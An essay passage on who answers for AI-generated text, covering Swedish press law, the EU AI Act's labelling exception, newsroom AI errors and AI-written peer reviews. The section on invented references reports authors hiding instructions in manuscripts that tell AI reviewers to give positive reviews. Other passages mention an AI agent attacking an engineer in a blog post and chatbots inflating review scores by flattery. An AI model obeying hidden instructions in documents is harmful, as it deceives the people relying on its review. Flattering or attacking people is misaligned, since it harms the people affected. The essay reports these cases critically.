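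Matthias made blame depend on knowledge, but the Swedish Act treats a person who is liable for a press offence as having known the content and allowed its publication. An editor therefore cannot avoid liability by having been unaware of the content, and agrees to this by taking the job.

The Chancellor of Justice, a senior government law officer, is the only public prosecutor for press offences and must normally act within six months of a periodical's publication. The builder may also bring charges privately. Unless both sides agree to do without a jury, nine jurors then decide whether the article was an offence, and at least six must agree to convict. If the jury acquits, no higher court can overturn the verdict. If it convicts, the judges can still acquit the editor or apply a milder penalty.

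In choosing the penalty, the court considers whether the newspaper published a proper correction. It can also order the newspaper to print the judgment if the builder asks for that. The builder can claim damages from the editor and from the newspaper's owner, even after the time limit for prosecution has passed. The claim against the owner matters in practice because an owner is more likely than an editor to be able to pay.

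In exchange for these risks, the editor has a legal veto over everything the newspaper publishes. The short time limit and the jury also make a conviction less likely than under ordinary criminal procedure, and reporters can write without expecting to be defendants. The editor's liability is reasonable because of this veto, without which the rule would punish someone for work that other people, or their software, did.

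### Editors appointed to go to prison

Some newspapers in the German Empire separated legal responsibility from editorial control. The press law of 1874 required each paper to name a responsible editor, and some papers that expected prosecution named a person with little or no say over the content. That person served the prison sentences while the real editors went on working. Germans called such a person a *Sitzredakteur*, or "sitting editor", because *sitzen* also means to be in prison.

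The practice was partly defensible, because the authorities jailed journalists for their political opinions and a straw editor kept an opposition newspaper going. But it also shows that naming a responsible person achieves little by itself. Courts tried and punished the named editor, with little effect on what the newspaper printed next, because the people who decided that were not on trial.

Under Sweden's *Freedom of the Press Act*, a periodical's owner becomes liable if the responsible editor held the post "for appearance's sake" or was manifestly incapable of using an editor's powers. Likewise, the responsible editor remains liable if the deputy is a sham. Anyone who lends their name to a periodical as its responsible editor without being qualified for the post can be fined or, in exceptionally serious cases, imprisoned for up to a year.

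This is the closest press law comes to a remedy for the moral crumple zone. A publisher might put out thousands of AI-written articles a day and pay a freelancer a small monthly fee to be the responsible editor. If the freelancer has no access to the publishing system, the appointment is plainly a sham and the owner should be liable. It is less clear how a court would treat a competent editor who has every formal power but far too many articles to read. "Manifestly incapable" might refer only to the person's abilities. But Mediemyndigheten requires that review be practically possible, which would give a court some reason to ask whether anyone could have done the job. The answer depends on how much text a human can check.

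### Publishing certificates for databases

Sweden had more trouble with an abuse that involved real editors. The owner of a database can apply for a publishing certificate, which brings the database under the constitutional protection of free expression. Companies that sold personal information took advantage of this protection. Swedish law set aside the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, wherever it conflicted with the constitutional laws on expression, so a company with a certificate could refuse a request to delete someone's data.

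One such company runs Lexbase, a paid database in which customers can look up people who have been through criminal proceedings. A man convicted in January 2011 asked the company to delete his data. According to the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union in *ND v Legal Newsdesk Sweden AB* (2026), the company did not do so at once and removed the conviction only in February 2024, under its own storage policy. He sued for 300,000 kronor, about €26,000. The company relied on its certificate, which under Swedish law left a defamation case as his only option.

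Defamation was a poor fit for his complaint. He had really been convicted, and he objected to a company still selling that fact more than a decade later. A database with a certificate must have a responsible editor, so a named person answered for it, but only under a branch of law concerned mainly with something else. The same could happen with AI. A named editor who answers only for defamation is of limited use to someone whose complaint is that a system keeps repeating private information.

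In a ruling on 9 July 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union set two limits on national law, according to its press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-199/24* (2026). A country may make exceptions to the GDPR for journalism and for academic, artistic or literary expression, but it may not set the GDPR aside for other purposes. It also may not limit people to a defamation claim when the GDPR gives them separate remedies.

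The Court also said that journalism must aim to inform the public or to communicate opinions or ideas. The publisher must prepare the material under ethical rules or a code of conduct, edit or adapt it, or at least follow an editorial policy, and verify the facts. Selling access to convictions did not appear to meet these conditions, though the Court left the final decision to the Swedish judges. Eriksson (2026) reported in *Efter förhandsavgörandet* that the case was back before the district court in Attunda that October.

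The Swedish privacy authority acted before the outcome was known. On 3 November 2026 it reprimanded Lexbase and three other search services, Krimfup, MrKoll and Upplysning, about which it had received some 3,800 complaints. All four had publishing certificates. Karpmyr (2026), in *IMY*, reports that MrKoll and Upplysning failed to respect people's right to have their data deleted, while Lexbase and Krimfup handled information about crimes unlawfully. The authority's head, Eric Leijonram, said that legislators had never intended the certificates to lead to search services of this kind, and cited recent rulings by the Swedish Supreme Court and the EU court. Lexbase and Krimfup may no longer show information about crimes in response to a search for a name, personal identity number or address, according to Kollega's *IMY* (2026).

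A certificate alone therefore no longer exempts a site from the GDPR. According to Lindahl's *The CJEU Sets Limits on Sweden's Ability*, a commentary from a Swedish law firm, the decisive question is whether the activity is genuinely journalistic, and the final judgment in the Lexbase case may be appealed. A site that published AI-generated profiles of private individuals without checking them would also have difficulty meeting the Court's conditions. It could obtain a certificate and appoint an editor, but it could not claim to have verified its facts.

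### What Article 50(4) requires

The EU's AI Act similarly exempts publishers that do real editorial work from a disclosure duty. Under Article 50(4), a deployer who uses AI to generate or alter text, and publishes it to inform the public on a matter of public interest, must disclose that the text was artificially generated or altered. The duty does not apply if the text has been through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), adopted on 20 July, explain how the Commission interprets these terms, but do not bind the courts.

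Text counts as published if a fairly large and open-ended number of unrelated people can read it, even behind a paywall. An internal company newsletter does not qualify. To inform the public, a text has to convey knowledge, opinions or facts. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, the courts, health, the environment, consumer protection and any economic, scientific or cultural development that people may reasonably debate. The European Commission gives as examples an article comparing the effects of diets on a disease, a listed company's report for investors and a storm warning on social media. The rule does not cover fantasy novels or most advertisements.

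The deployer is whoever decides to use the AI system and how to use it. A newspaper is therefore the deployer when its staff draft articles with AI, and the journalists are not separately liable for a missing label. A platform that only hosts the text is not a deployer. The rule fits outside contributors less well. When Ricardo Hausmann condensed his column with AI before sending it to the Financial Times, the newspaper had no authority over that decision. On the Commission's reading, the columnist would probably have the duty to label such a column, despite not controlling how it is published, although the newspaper's own editing might bring the column within the exception.

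The European Commission defines human review under the exception as a deliberate examination of a text's substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement, who must at least check the facts. Editorial control means that someone such as an editor-in-chief can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and actually does so. It is not enough to correct the grammar, have an editorial policy, leave the review to software or approve a text without engaging with its claims. If AI makes a substantive change after a human has approved the text, the exception no longer applies.

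The individual, editorial board or publishing company that holds editorial responsibility must have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including the review. Readers should be able to easily find the identity and contact details of the responsible person, company or post, for instance in a website's legal information or a printed paper's colophon.

The European Media Freedom Act, a 2024 law on media services, already defined editorial responsibility differently, as effective control over the selection and organisation of content, whether or not national law makes anyone liable for it. Under the AI Act guidelines, by contrast, somebody should be legally responsible. The Commission wants the two definitions interpreted consistently but treats them as distinct.

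The person who holds editorial responsibility under the AI Act has a much lighter burden than a Swedish responsible editor. The Act penalises a missing label but not a false statement in a reviewed text. If a newspaper's editor checks an AI-written article about a council budget, misses a wrong figure and publishes it unlabelled, the newspaper has probably complied with Article 50(4). Whether anyone has to correct the figure depends on press codes and national law. The Act also does not presume that the responsible person knew what the text contained. It relies on other institutions to give editorial responsibility practical consequences, and where those are weak, the exception to the labelling rule gives readers little more than someone to contact.

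### Four summaries of one council decision

A town council votes to close its swimming pool next year unless a buyer comes forward. A reporter covers the vote, and the local newspaper's AI system writes a three-sentence summary for the top of the page. The guidelines include a similar example, and the result depends on what happens next.

In one version, the editor compares the summary with the article and the council's minutes, corrects the closing date and approves it. The company that owns the newspaper is legally responsible for it and gives its contact details on the website. The newspaper does not need to label the summary.

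In another case, the editor does all of this, but an hour later an AI tool shortens the approved text for the newspaper's app and drops the condition about a buyer. The app now tells readers that the pool will close, with no conditions. The newspaper must label this version because nobody has reviewed its wording. A second check by the editor would presumably restore the exception from labelling. Shortening a summary can remove its conditions, and without the rule the editor's approval would cover a claim she had never seen. These are reasons to apply the rule even to a small change in a short text, where it seems strict.

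Suppose instead that a second AI system checks the summary against the article and the editor only corrects the grammar. The European Commission lists almost exactly this arrangement among its examples of text that still needs a label. The second system may be good at finding errors, perhaps better than a tired editor, and the labelled text would then be more accurate than many unlabelled ones. The rule makes more sense as a test of whether someone can answer for the text than as a test of accuracy. If the mayor calls to complain, an editor who only corrected the grammar cannot explain why the newspaper believed the summary.

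Finally, a resident asks a chatbot what the council decided and receives the same three sentences. Article 50(4) does not apply because only she can see the answer, so nobody has published it. Another part of Article 50 requires the chatbot's provider to make sure she knows she is dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. But no human has checked the answer, and nobody holds editorial responsibility for it. The same would be true if ten thousand residents asked the question and were all told that the pool would definitely close.

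### What signatories of the Code of Practice promise

Publishers can show that they comply by signing the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts wrote and the Commission published on 10 June. Signatories that publish AI text without review agree to mark it with an icon or equivalent label built around the letters "AI". The label should be where readers will see it without clicking, such as near the headline. Signatories may limit the label to the part of a text that AI wrote or altered.

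Organisations that want to use the exception need a policy for reviewing text before publication. It must give the name, role and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility, and describe the procedures and staff that ensure adequate review. News organisations that already follow editorial standards under national or EU media law may rely on their existing procedures. This spares newspapers some paperwork, but it depends on procedures designed for human reporters working equally well on AI drafts.

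Signatories do not have to record the review of each text. A small newsroom would find such records a burden, but without them the exception is hard to police. An inspector can establish that a policy exists and that someone is assigned to review AI text. But if there are no notes or change history, she would struggle to tell whether anyone examined the council summary or just clicked "approve". The handbook to Britain's press code, by contrast, expects editors to have such evidence.

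About 190 organisations had signed the Code by the end of July 2026, and about half were small or new companies (European Commission, 2026). The Lithuanian news sites Delfi, 15min and Lrytas signed the section for deployers. Many of that section's other signatories are consultancies, marketing firms and technology companies, which have no newsroom procedures and so have more to gain from a ready-made policy.

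Signing the code is voluntary and does not prove that a publisher has obeyed the law. Authorities will focus on whether signatories keep their promises, and may treat those promises as a reason to reduce a fine. Publishers that do not sign must demonstrate compliance another way. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, expects them to face greater scrutiny.

### Enforcement

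The maximum fine for breaking Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies the lower figure applies, so a local newspaper with a turnover of €2 million would risk at most €60,000. When setting a fine, authorities must consider how serious the breach was and whether it was deliberate. Under the European Commission's guidelines, AI-generated text published before 2 August 2026 needs no label, but text generated before that date and published afterwards does. EU legislators gave some AI companies until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their systems' output, but gave publishers no extra time to label text.

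National market surveillance authorities, which are part of the EU's system for checking that products comply with the law, do most of the enforcing. To enforce Article 50(4), they must judge whether an editor engaged with the substance of an article. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain to them. A reader could report that a newspaper had published an unlabelled AI article without review, but would rarely have the evidence, because the newspaper holds it. The authority could ask the newspaper how it labels and reviews text, which an independent newsroom may well resent. Evidently to address this concern, the Code provides that its commitments on review leave editorial independence and the protection of sources intact.

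Garina predicted in June that legal uncertainty would persist until authorities had developed an enforcement practice. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the exception means. The Court received the Lexbase case in March 2024 and gave its judgment in July 2026. At that pace, if a national court referred a question about human review on the day the rule took effect, the Court would answer it at the end of 2028.

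### A label or a responsible person

The exception lets publishers hide their use of AI from readers, including in the text that most people read, because established newspapers have editors and can meet its conditions. For example, if The Wall Street Journal's staff had reviewed the substance of Stanley Druckenmiller's column and checked its facts, the EU rule would probably not have required a label.

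Defenders of the exception can reply that a label gives readers very little information. According to the European Commission's Code, labels are meant to inform people about a text's artificial origin, not its trustworthiness. A resident who reads "AI generated" above the council summary does not learn from the label whether the pool is closing or whom to ask. If an editor has checked the summary and the newspaper takes responsibility for it, she has better grounds for believing it and someone to complain to if it is wrong.

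The exception also gives publishers a reason to check AI-generated text, since doing so lets them avoid a label that they may expect to put readers off. If every AI-assisted article needed the same label, it would not distinguish a newspaper that paid an editor to verify its summaries from a website that verified nothing. Because reviewed text can go unlabelled, the label serves as a rough warning that nobody has vouched for the text. That warning will become less reliable if careful newspapers voluntarily label their reviewed AI text, as some readers would like.

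The reply is convincing for news reports. Readers of a council summary mainly want it to be accurate, and a responsible publisher makes that more likely than a label does. The reply is less convincing for opinion columns and personal essays, because fact-checking cannot establish whose thinking they contain. The EU already treats realistic AI-generated images, audio and video more strictly than text. An editor who approves a fake photograph of the council meeting still has to disclose that it is artificial. A photograph seems to show that something happened in front of a camera, and an editor's approval does not make that true. A first-person essay similarly seems to describe its author's experience, yet the exception covers it.

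Legislators could have required both a responsible person and a label, with publishers naming someone responsible for all AI text on matters of public interest and disclosing AI use in the kinds of writing where it changes what readers think they are reading. The two duties currently also differ in how visible they must be. The European Commission does not accept an AI label that appears only in a website's terms of use, because people often do not read them, but it lets publishers put the contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility in the terms and conditions. If that person is supposed to be worth more to readers than a label, the name should appear beside the article.

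## Checking before publication: editors and peer reviewers

Editors and reviewers have always checked some claims and taken the rest on trust, and many of the errors that AI systems make are in the claims taken on trust. The EU exception nevertheless assumes that a person who has reviewed a text knows whether it is sound.

### What each check covers

A news editor reads a reporter's draft to see whether it makes sense, treats people fairly, gives sources for its claims and is legally safe to publish. She may query a figure that looks odd, but she normally assumes that the reporter attended the events described and copied the quotations correctly. If the story is wrong, the publication answers for it, and in some countries so does the responsible editor.

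A fact-checker tests some of the editor's assumptions. She compares each claim in the text with notes, recordings and documents, and often contacts the people quoted. She still has to trust that a document is genuine and that a source told the truth. Readers rarely learn her name, and the publication is responsible for whatever she misses. Many stories are never fact-checked. Wired normally expects a first-time contributor's story to be fact-checked and to get a second edit from a senior editor, but Tobitt reports that the story by the fictitious Margaux Blanchard got neither a proper fact-check nor the second edit.

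Peer reviewers are researchers who advise a journal or conference on whether to publish a paper in their field. They judge whether the methods suit the question, whether the evidence supports the conclusions and whether the result is new. They seldom repeat an experiment, and they assume the authors did the work they describe and read the papers they cite. If the paper turns out to be false, the authors are responsible for it and the journal's editors for having accepted it. The reviewers are usually anonymous and carry no public responsibility.

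### Why reviewers stay anonymous

Researchers accept anonymous peer review partly because reviewers only advise. A named editor makes the decision, knows who the reviewers are and can stop using a bad one. Anonymity also protects honest criticism, because a young researcher who recommends rejecting a senior colleague's paper may later need that colleague's support for a job or a grant.

In November 2025 a leak removed that protection at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a large AI conference that reviews and publishes papers much as a journal would. ICLR (2025) reported that someone had exploited a flaw in OpenReview, the website that handled its reviewing, and circulated the names of authors and reviewers for more than ten thousand papers. According to ICLR's later account, reports of threats, harassment and attempted collusion followed immediately, and reviewers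 felt pressure to change their scores. The organisers restored all scores to what they were before authors and reviewers began their discussion, and gave every paper a new area chair, the senior researcher who weighs the reviews and recommends a decision.

The leak is good evidence for hiding reviewers' names while a decision is pending, but weaker evidence for hiding them permanently, because authors have less to gain from threatening a reviewer once the decision is final. Either way, reviewers answer privately to the organisers, who can hold them accountable only if they can recognise a careless review.

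### Three failures in newsrooms

In November 2022 a team at the technology site CNET began using an in-house AI tool to draft short explainers about personal finance. Editors wrote the outlines, then expanded and edited the drafts. After someone found factual errors in one story, the team audited all 77 and corrected 41 of them. Connie Guglielmo, the editor-in-chief, said a small number needed substantial correction, and several others had lesser faults such as transposed numbers, incomplete company names or vague language.

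The figure of 41 therefore overstates how many stories were seriously wrong, and without a similar audit of human-written explainers, nobody can say how much worse the AI drafts were. The tool is also long out of date. But the case is still instructive because CNET's editors worked on every draft and improved the text without comparing every figure with a source. A transposed number reads as smoothly as a correct one, and an editor used to reporters taking figures from a source may not notice that no reporter did so for this draft.

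In May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times and The Philadelphia Inquirer published a summer reading list that included nonexistent books. Marco Buscaglia, a freelance journalist, had used AI to produce the list for King Features, a company that sells ready-made material to newspapers. King Features said he had not disclosed his use of AI. The Sun-Times admitted that nobody on its editorial team had reviewed the section and that it had not told readers the material came from outside.

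A few minutes with a library catalogue would have exposed the list, but the newspaper did not check it. King Features ended its relationship with Buscaglia, who said he felt bad that the company and the Sun-Times were "taking the shrapnel". The newspaper could not pass all the responsibility to him, just as mirror.co.uk could not pass it all to its news agency in 2014. The Sun-Times has since required outside material to meet the newspaper's own editorial standards and carry a clear label, but this will help only if the newspaper also gives someone time to read the material.

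Ars Technica, another technology site, fired its senior AI reporter, Benj Edwards, in early 2026 over quotations that an AI system had invented. Edwards was writing about Scott Shambaugh, a software engineer whom an AI agent had attacked in a blog post. Edwards tried to use an AI tool to extract quotations from Shambaugh's account. When the tool refused to process the text, he pasted it into ChatGPT and got paraphrases that he mistook for Shambaugh's words. He was working while ill and did not compare them with the original.

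An ordinary edit was unlikely to catch this, because editors normally trust a reporter's quotations. A fact-checker could have caught it in minutes, since the original was a public web page. The New York Times made a similar mistake that spring, when it printed an AI-generated summary of the Canadian politician Pierre Poilievre's views as a quotation. Its editors wrote in a note that the reporter should have checked the tool's output.

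Both publications held the reporter responsible, which seems fair but incomplete. Each reporter chose to use the tool and could easily have checked the source. But Ars Technica also banned its reporters from using AI to generate, extract or summarise anything they attribute to a named source. This is better than just telling editors to be more careful, because it removes a step that produces convincing errors.

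### Nine minutes a story

The checks that these newsrooms missed were quick, but even a quick check takes time, and AI lets a reporter file far more stories than anyone can check. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, described how the business site Quartz relied on one person, Cris Tolomia, for nearly all its daily web reporting. At least 52 articles appeared under Tolomia's name on 8 October 2026. Over an eight-hour day, that allows

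480 minutes ÷ 52 stories ≈ 9.2 minutes per story.

Waugh estimated the output at about 20,000 words a day, or some 385 words a story. At a normal reading speed of around 240 words a minute, reading a story once would take more than a minute and a half. That would leave seven and a half minutes to choose the subject and to draft, check and publish the story.

There is no standard time for a fact-check, so this comparison uses a low estimate. If each story contains ten names, figures, dates or quotations that need checking, and each takes two minutes to find in a source and compare, checking one story would take 20 minutes. That is more than twice the time available for the whole story, and checking all 52 would take over 17 hours. Even at one minute per claim, checking them all would take eight hours and 40 minutes, with no time to telephone a company and wait for an answer.

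Most of these articles were rewrites of other outlets' work, which makes them easier to check. But comparing a rewrite with its source can only show that the rewrite is faithful, not that the source is right. Quartz had already run into this problem with an earlier byline, the "Quartz Intelligence Newsroom", under which an AI system published 20 stories in a day. According to Gizmodo's *Quartz’s New AI Slop Is Regurgitated AI Slop*, some of the sources for those stories were themselves AI-generated. An editor could have confirmed that such a story matched its source and still published a fabrication.

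Other newsrooms use AI for drafting at a pace that leaves time for checking. Nick Lichtenberg of Fortune, whom The Currency presents as unusually productive, once wrote seven stories in a day with AI's help. That is nearly 70 minutes per story, enough for the ten-claim check and some reporting. In Cleveland, editor Leila Atassi oversees an "AI rewrite desk" that turns reporters' material into articles. Reporters there produce as many stories a week as before, and Atassi told Columbia Journalism Review that they had gained an extra day for reporting in the field. She has an interest in the experiment's success, but her account shows that a publisher can use the time AI saves for something other than more articles.

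A publisher can also limit how much AI-assisted output each person must review. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture* reports that Scroll, an Indian news site, did so after staff grew tired of checking AI-assisted text more closely than they would have checked a colleague's. Promising such a limit seems more useful than a general commitment to human oversight, because an outsider can divide the number of stories by the number of reviewers to see whether the promise is plausible.

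### The moral crumple zone

An editor who must approve more text than she can read risks ending up in what the anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone". The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's version, blaming a human operator protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples was Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot had disengaged, and the pilots faced a confusing situation with little practice at flying by hand at that altitude. They made mistakes, but other people had designed the system that left them badly prepared.

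This description does not fit Benj Edwards well, because he controlled the step that went wrong. It fits better when an employer sets the number of articles, chooses the AI system and then blames the last person to click "approve".

Giving that person more time would help, but people also tend to trust automated output too much. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton business school call one form of this "cognitive surrender", in which people hand over judgement, effort and responsibility to AI, especially when its answers are fluent and confident. In their three studies of 1,372 people, as summarised by the Reuters Institute, participants adopted AI answers even when the researchers had deliberately made them wrong, and became more confident regardless. Professional editors may be more sceptical, and probably are just after catching a fabrication, but an editor who has approved two hundred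 sound summaries in a row has little reason to check the next one carefully.

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a related difficulty in industrial control rooms. Automation leaves people to supervise the machine and take over when it fails, but deprives them of the practice they need to do this well. In a newsroom, a young reporter who has rarely built a story from notes may not know where drafts tend to go wrong.

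Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, interviewed 16 people in Germany, China and Malaysia and asked who should be responsible for AI-related errors. The interviewees worked in editorial, technical, management and legal jobs at public broadcasters, commercial and state-affiliated outlets, and media technology companies. Six held a human author or editor responsible, though most of the six were answering hypothetical questions. A German broadcast journalist described a real case in which a colleague had to leave her position over an AI-generated image in a news report. The journalist pitied her because she had been busy and stressed, but thought the outcome was right, saying "we own our stories".

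Others said they could check little. An early-career Chinese journalist said that pay and resources limited verification, and that the most a reporter could show was a source for every sentence. An editor and manager at a German public broadcaster placed responsibility on management, because no organisation could employ 15,000 people to check what its AI systems wrote. She made an exception for staff who were negligent or ignored procedures. But she also said she might use her own AI assistant at work, because the approved one did not meet all her needs. Under her own rule, she could be responsible for that assistant's errors, even though her employer had not supplied an adequate tool.

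Yu and colleagues conclude that approval means little unless the people held responsible can recognise, scrutinise and influence the decisions that shaped the text. Sixteen interviews cannot show how common the problem is, but two small tests support their argument. In one, they asked three AI systems an open question that a published German investigation answered. Two failed to find the figures and the third gave wrong ones, but all three answered correctly when given the investigation's web address. An editor checking a draft based on the first answers could verify every sentence without learning that the investigation existed.

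In the other test, AI systems rewrote 12 news articles for five kinds of reader. The rewrites kept the main idea but only about 75% of the details that a researcher, with a journalist's help, had marked as essential. Telling the systems to preserve meaning raised that share by about five percentage points. The town council's summary that dropped the condition about a buyer contains this kind of error, and a newspaper producing hundreds of versions could not read them all to catch such errors. Responsibility should then extend to whoever decided to generate the versions and chose how to test them. The EU rule would treat these versions as unreviewed, but it would not give the editor more time to review them.

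### Reviews that AI systems wrote

Academic reviewing has the same shortage of attention, and some reviewers have responded by having AI write their reviews. For its 2026 conference, ICLR collected 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, an average of more than four each. Pangram, a company that makes software for detecting AI text, estimated that AI had written 15,899 of the reviews (21%) entirely. It found some AI involvement in more than half.

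The 21% figure is uncertain. *Sem-Detect* (2026), a rival detection method, classed 5% of the reviews of about 600 randomly sampled ICLR papers as AI-generated, while Pangram's detector classed 24% of them that way.

| Detector | AI-generated | Human-written, AI-refined | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram's EditLens | 24% | 32% | 44% |
| Sem-Detect | 5% | 61% | 34% |

The true figures for this sample are unknown, but both methods indicate that AI contributed to most of the reviews. Their estimates differ mainly in how often AI wrote the entire review. Whether it did matters for responsibility, because a reviewer who pastes the paper into an AI tool and submits the result may be unable to defend the review, unlike one who reads the paper, forms a view and has AI tidy the prose. It is hard to tell from the finished text which of these happened.

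Fully AI-written reviews gave slightly higher scores than human-written ones, averaging about 4.4 against 4.1, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review* (2025). Pangram attributed this to chatbots' tendency to tell people what they want to hear. But reviewers may have delegated different papers from the ones they read themselves, so the gap alone does not prove that AI scores papers more leniently.

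ICLR (2025) required reviewers who used AI to disclose it and held them responsible for whatever it wrote. A review with false claims or invented references could get the reviewer's own submissions rejected. To find such reviews, the organisers ran two detectors and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs then judged quality themselves, and ICLR will drop reviewers whom the chairs repeatedly flagged for poor work. It did not penalise reviewers for getting help with the writing if their judgements were sound.

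ICML, another large AI conference, was stricter. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because reviewers connected with them had broken its rules on AI. These were "reciprocal" reviewers, who review other people's papers as a condition of submitting their own. The penalty shows that organisers can hold a reviewer to account without publishing a name, but it can also punish co-authors who reviewed nothing.

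Large-scale enforcement also risks punishing innocent reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites evidence that detectors often classify human reviews as AI-written when the reviewer only used AI to polish them. Wrongly flagging just 1% of reviews at a conference of ICLR's size would mean about 760 false accusations. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) is named for this difficulty. ICLR's approach avoids much of it because an area chair can tell whether a review makes false claims about the paper without knowing whether a person or an AI wrote the review.

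### Invented references and hidden instructions

Peer reviewers also miss AI errors in papers. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, cited sources that do not exist, although three to five reviewers had read each paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined every paper published at three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one invented reference. About half of these were at EMNLP 2025, the most recent of the three conferences, including more than 100 in the main programme or its companion series, *Findings*.

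Reviewers at NeurIPS missed invented references in about 1% of papers, even though they were experts in the technology that invents them. That is a small share, and an invented reference does not make a paper's experiment wrong. The reviewers probably missed them because checking whether references exist was never really part of the job. Before AI made it possible to invent a plausible reference by accident, doing so took deliberate dishonesty, so reviewers could reasonably assume that authors had at least seen the works they cited.

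In July 2025 some authors were found to have tried to exploit reviewers' use of AI. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025) identified 18 manuscripts on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, that contained instructions to AI systems. The authors had used white text or tiny type to hide the instructions from human readers. The simplest instructions were to write a positive review, and others gave a detailed framework for the evaluation. One defence was that the text was a trap for reviewers who broke the rules by using AI. The study rejects this because the instructions consistently favoured the authors. Authors setting a trap could just as easily have told the AI system to mention an irrelevant word, which would have exposed the reviewer without improving the score.

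### A limit on submissions

arXiv does not peer-review papers, but its volunteer moderators check that they meet basic scholarly standards. Their workload has grown quickly. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, announced that from 1 October nobody could submit more than two papers a month, and called the limit a stopgap. Before AI, she explained, there was a practical limit to how many independent papers one person could write, and moderators dealt individually with the few people who went far beyond it.

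| Month | Submissions to arXiv |
|---|---|
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026, the last month before the cap | 40,363 |
| October 2026, the first month under the cap | 42,152 |

The October figure was a record, about 4% higher than September's (Times Higher Education, *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap*, 2026). The cap may have had little effect on the total partly because it applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to every author. The astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) predicted that large collaborations would take turns submitting. But submissions might have risen faster without the cap, and one month is too short to tell.

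Total submissions may be the wrong measure anyway. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault (2026) that a fairly small proportion of authors were sending many low-quality papers and taking up a disproportionate share of moderators' time. This could delay other people's papers by days or weeks. If the cap stops those authors from crowding out everyone else, it may work even while submissions rise. But the cap applies per person, so it also delays a productive researcher with three good papers and doesn't stop someone from submitting two bad ones every month.

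arXiv has tried judging people as well as counting papers. Since January 2026 new authors have needed an endorsement from an established one, and in May arXiv announced year-long bans for researchers who submit careless AI-generated work. An endorsement requires a second person to put some reputation behind the newcomer, and a ban gives an author a reason to check a paper before sending it. Both move some of the work of checking back to the people who produce the papers, who can now produce them much faster than moderators can read them.

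### Could AI do the checking?

The obvious way to handle a large volume of AI text is to have AI systems check it, and some newsrooms already do. Reuters Institute's *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* describes publishers in the United States, Canada, Croatia and Italy that use AI systems to research, write and fact-check. A checking system is not subject to fatigue, and it can look for patterns across thousands of texts that an editor reading one at a time would miss.

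ICLR's search for invented references is a good model of how to divide the work between software and people. Software extracted each paper's references and searched for them in bibliographic databases and on the web. It made many mistakes, for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so area chairs examined the flagged references and programme chairs then checked them again by hand. At least three people looked at each flagged paper before the conference rejected it, and authors could appeal.

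This worked because the software produced something that a person could verify. A cited paper either exists or does not, and a wrongly accused author can produce it. A detector's finding that a review "sounds like AI" cannot be checked this way. The same principle would suit a newsroom. An AI checker that shows each claim beside the passage that supports it could cut the two-minute check in the Quartz example to perhaps 20 seconds, so ten claims would take just over three minutes. The editor would still have to read the passages, and Veronika Macurova Krizova, who is in charge of responsible AI at Czech Television, warned Reuters Institute that it is "very easy not to open the citation snippets".

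AI checkers can also share a writer's blind spots. If the writing system never found the German investigation, a checker that searches the same way may miss it too. In peer review, authors also have an incentive to manipulate the checker. If a conference used one AI system to review every paper, an author who found a hidden instruction that worked on it could keep using that instruction, whereas human reviewers at least differ from one another. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* cites a survey of more than 2,000 machine-learning researchers that found them divided on whether conferences should produce official AI reviews.

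When an AI checker misses a falsehood, the publisher that relied on it should be held responsible, for the same reason that a newspaper is responsible for the agency copy it prints. The checker's supplier may owe the publisher an explanation or money, but readers have no relationship with the supplier. Within the publisher, it would be unfair to blame an editor who never saw the claim. It would be fairer to hold responsible whoever decided that the checker was good enough to replace her, and that person needs evidence for the decision. Factchequeado, a fact-checking organisation that serves Spanish speakers in the United States, negotiated regular automated tests with its chatbot's supplier and runs its own tests every two weeks. A newsroom could similarly have an editor fully check a random sample of the stories that its AI checker had passed. If she found one false claim in every 500, the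 newsroom might be able to defend relying on the checker for sports results, but it would find this much harder to defend for court reports, where that one claim could be an invented conviction.

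## Corrections in print and in AI systems

Even with only one false claim in every 500 stories, a website that published 50 stories a day would publish a false claim about every ten days. Newspapers have a procedure for dealing with such errors after publication. AI companies can change what a chatbot is likely to say in future, but that is only part of what a newspaper correction does.

### How a newspaper corrects an error

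Suppose a local newspaper reports that the council will close its swimming pool in March, when the council had said May, and a reader calls to complain. News Co/Lab's *Fixing our mistakes, in public* (2020), from a project at Arizona State University, describes what should happen next, using the publisher Gannett and the Associated Press as models. The reporter tells a superior immediately, and editors decide whether the newspaper was wrong. If it was, they add a dated notice at the end of the article that repeats the error, gives the right month and acknowledges whose fault it was. Under Britain's press code, the notice must also be prominent.

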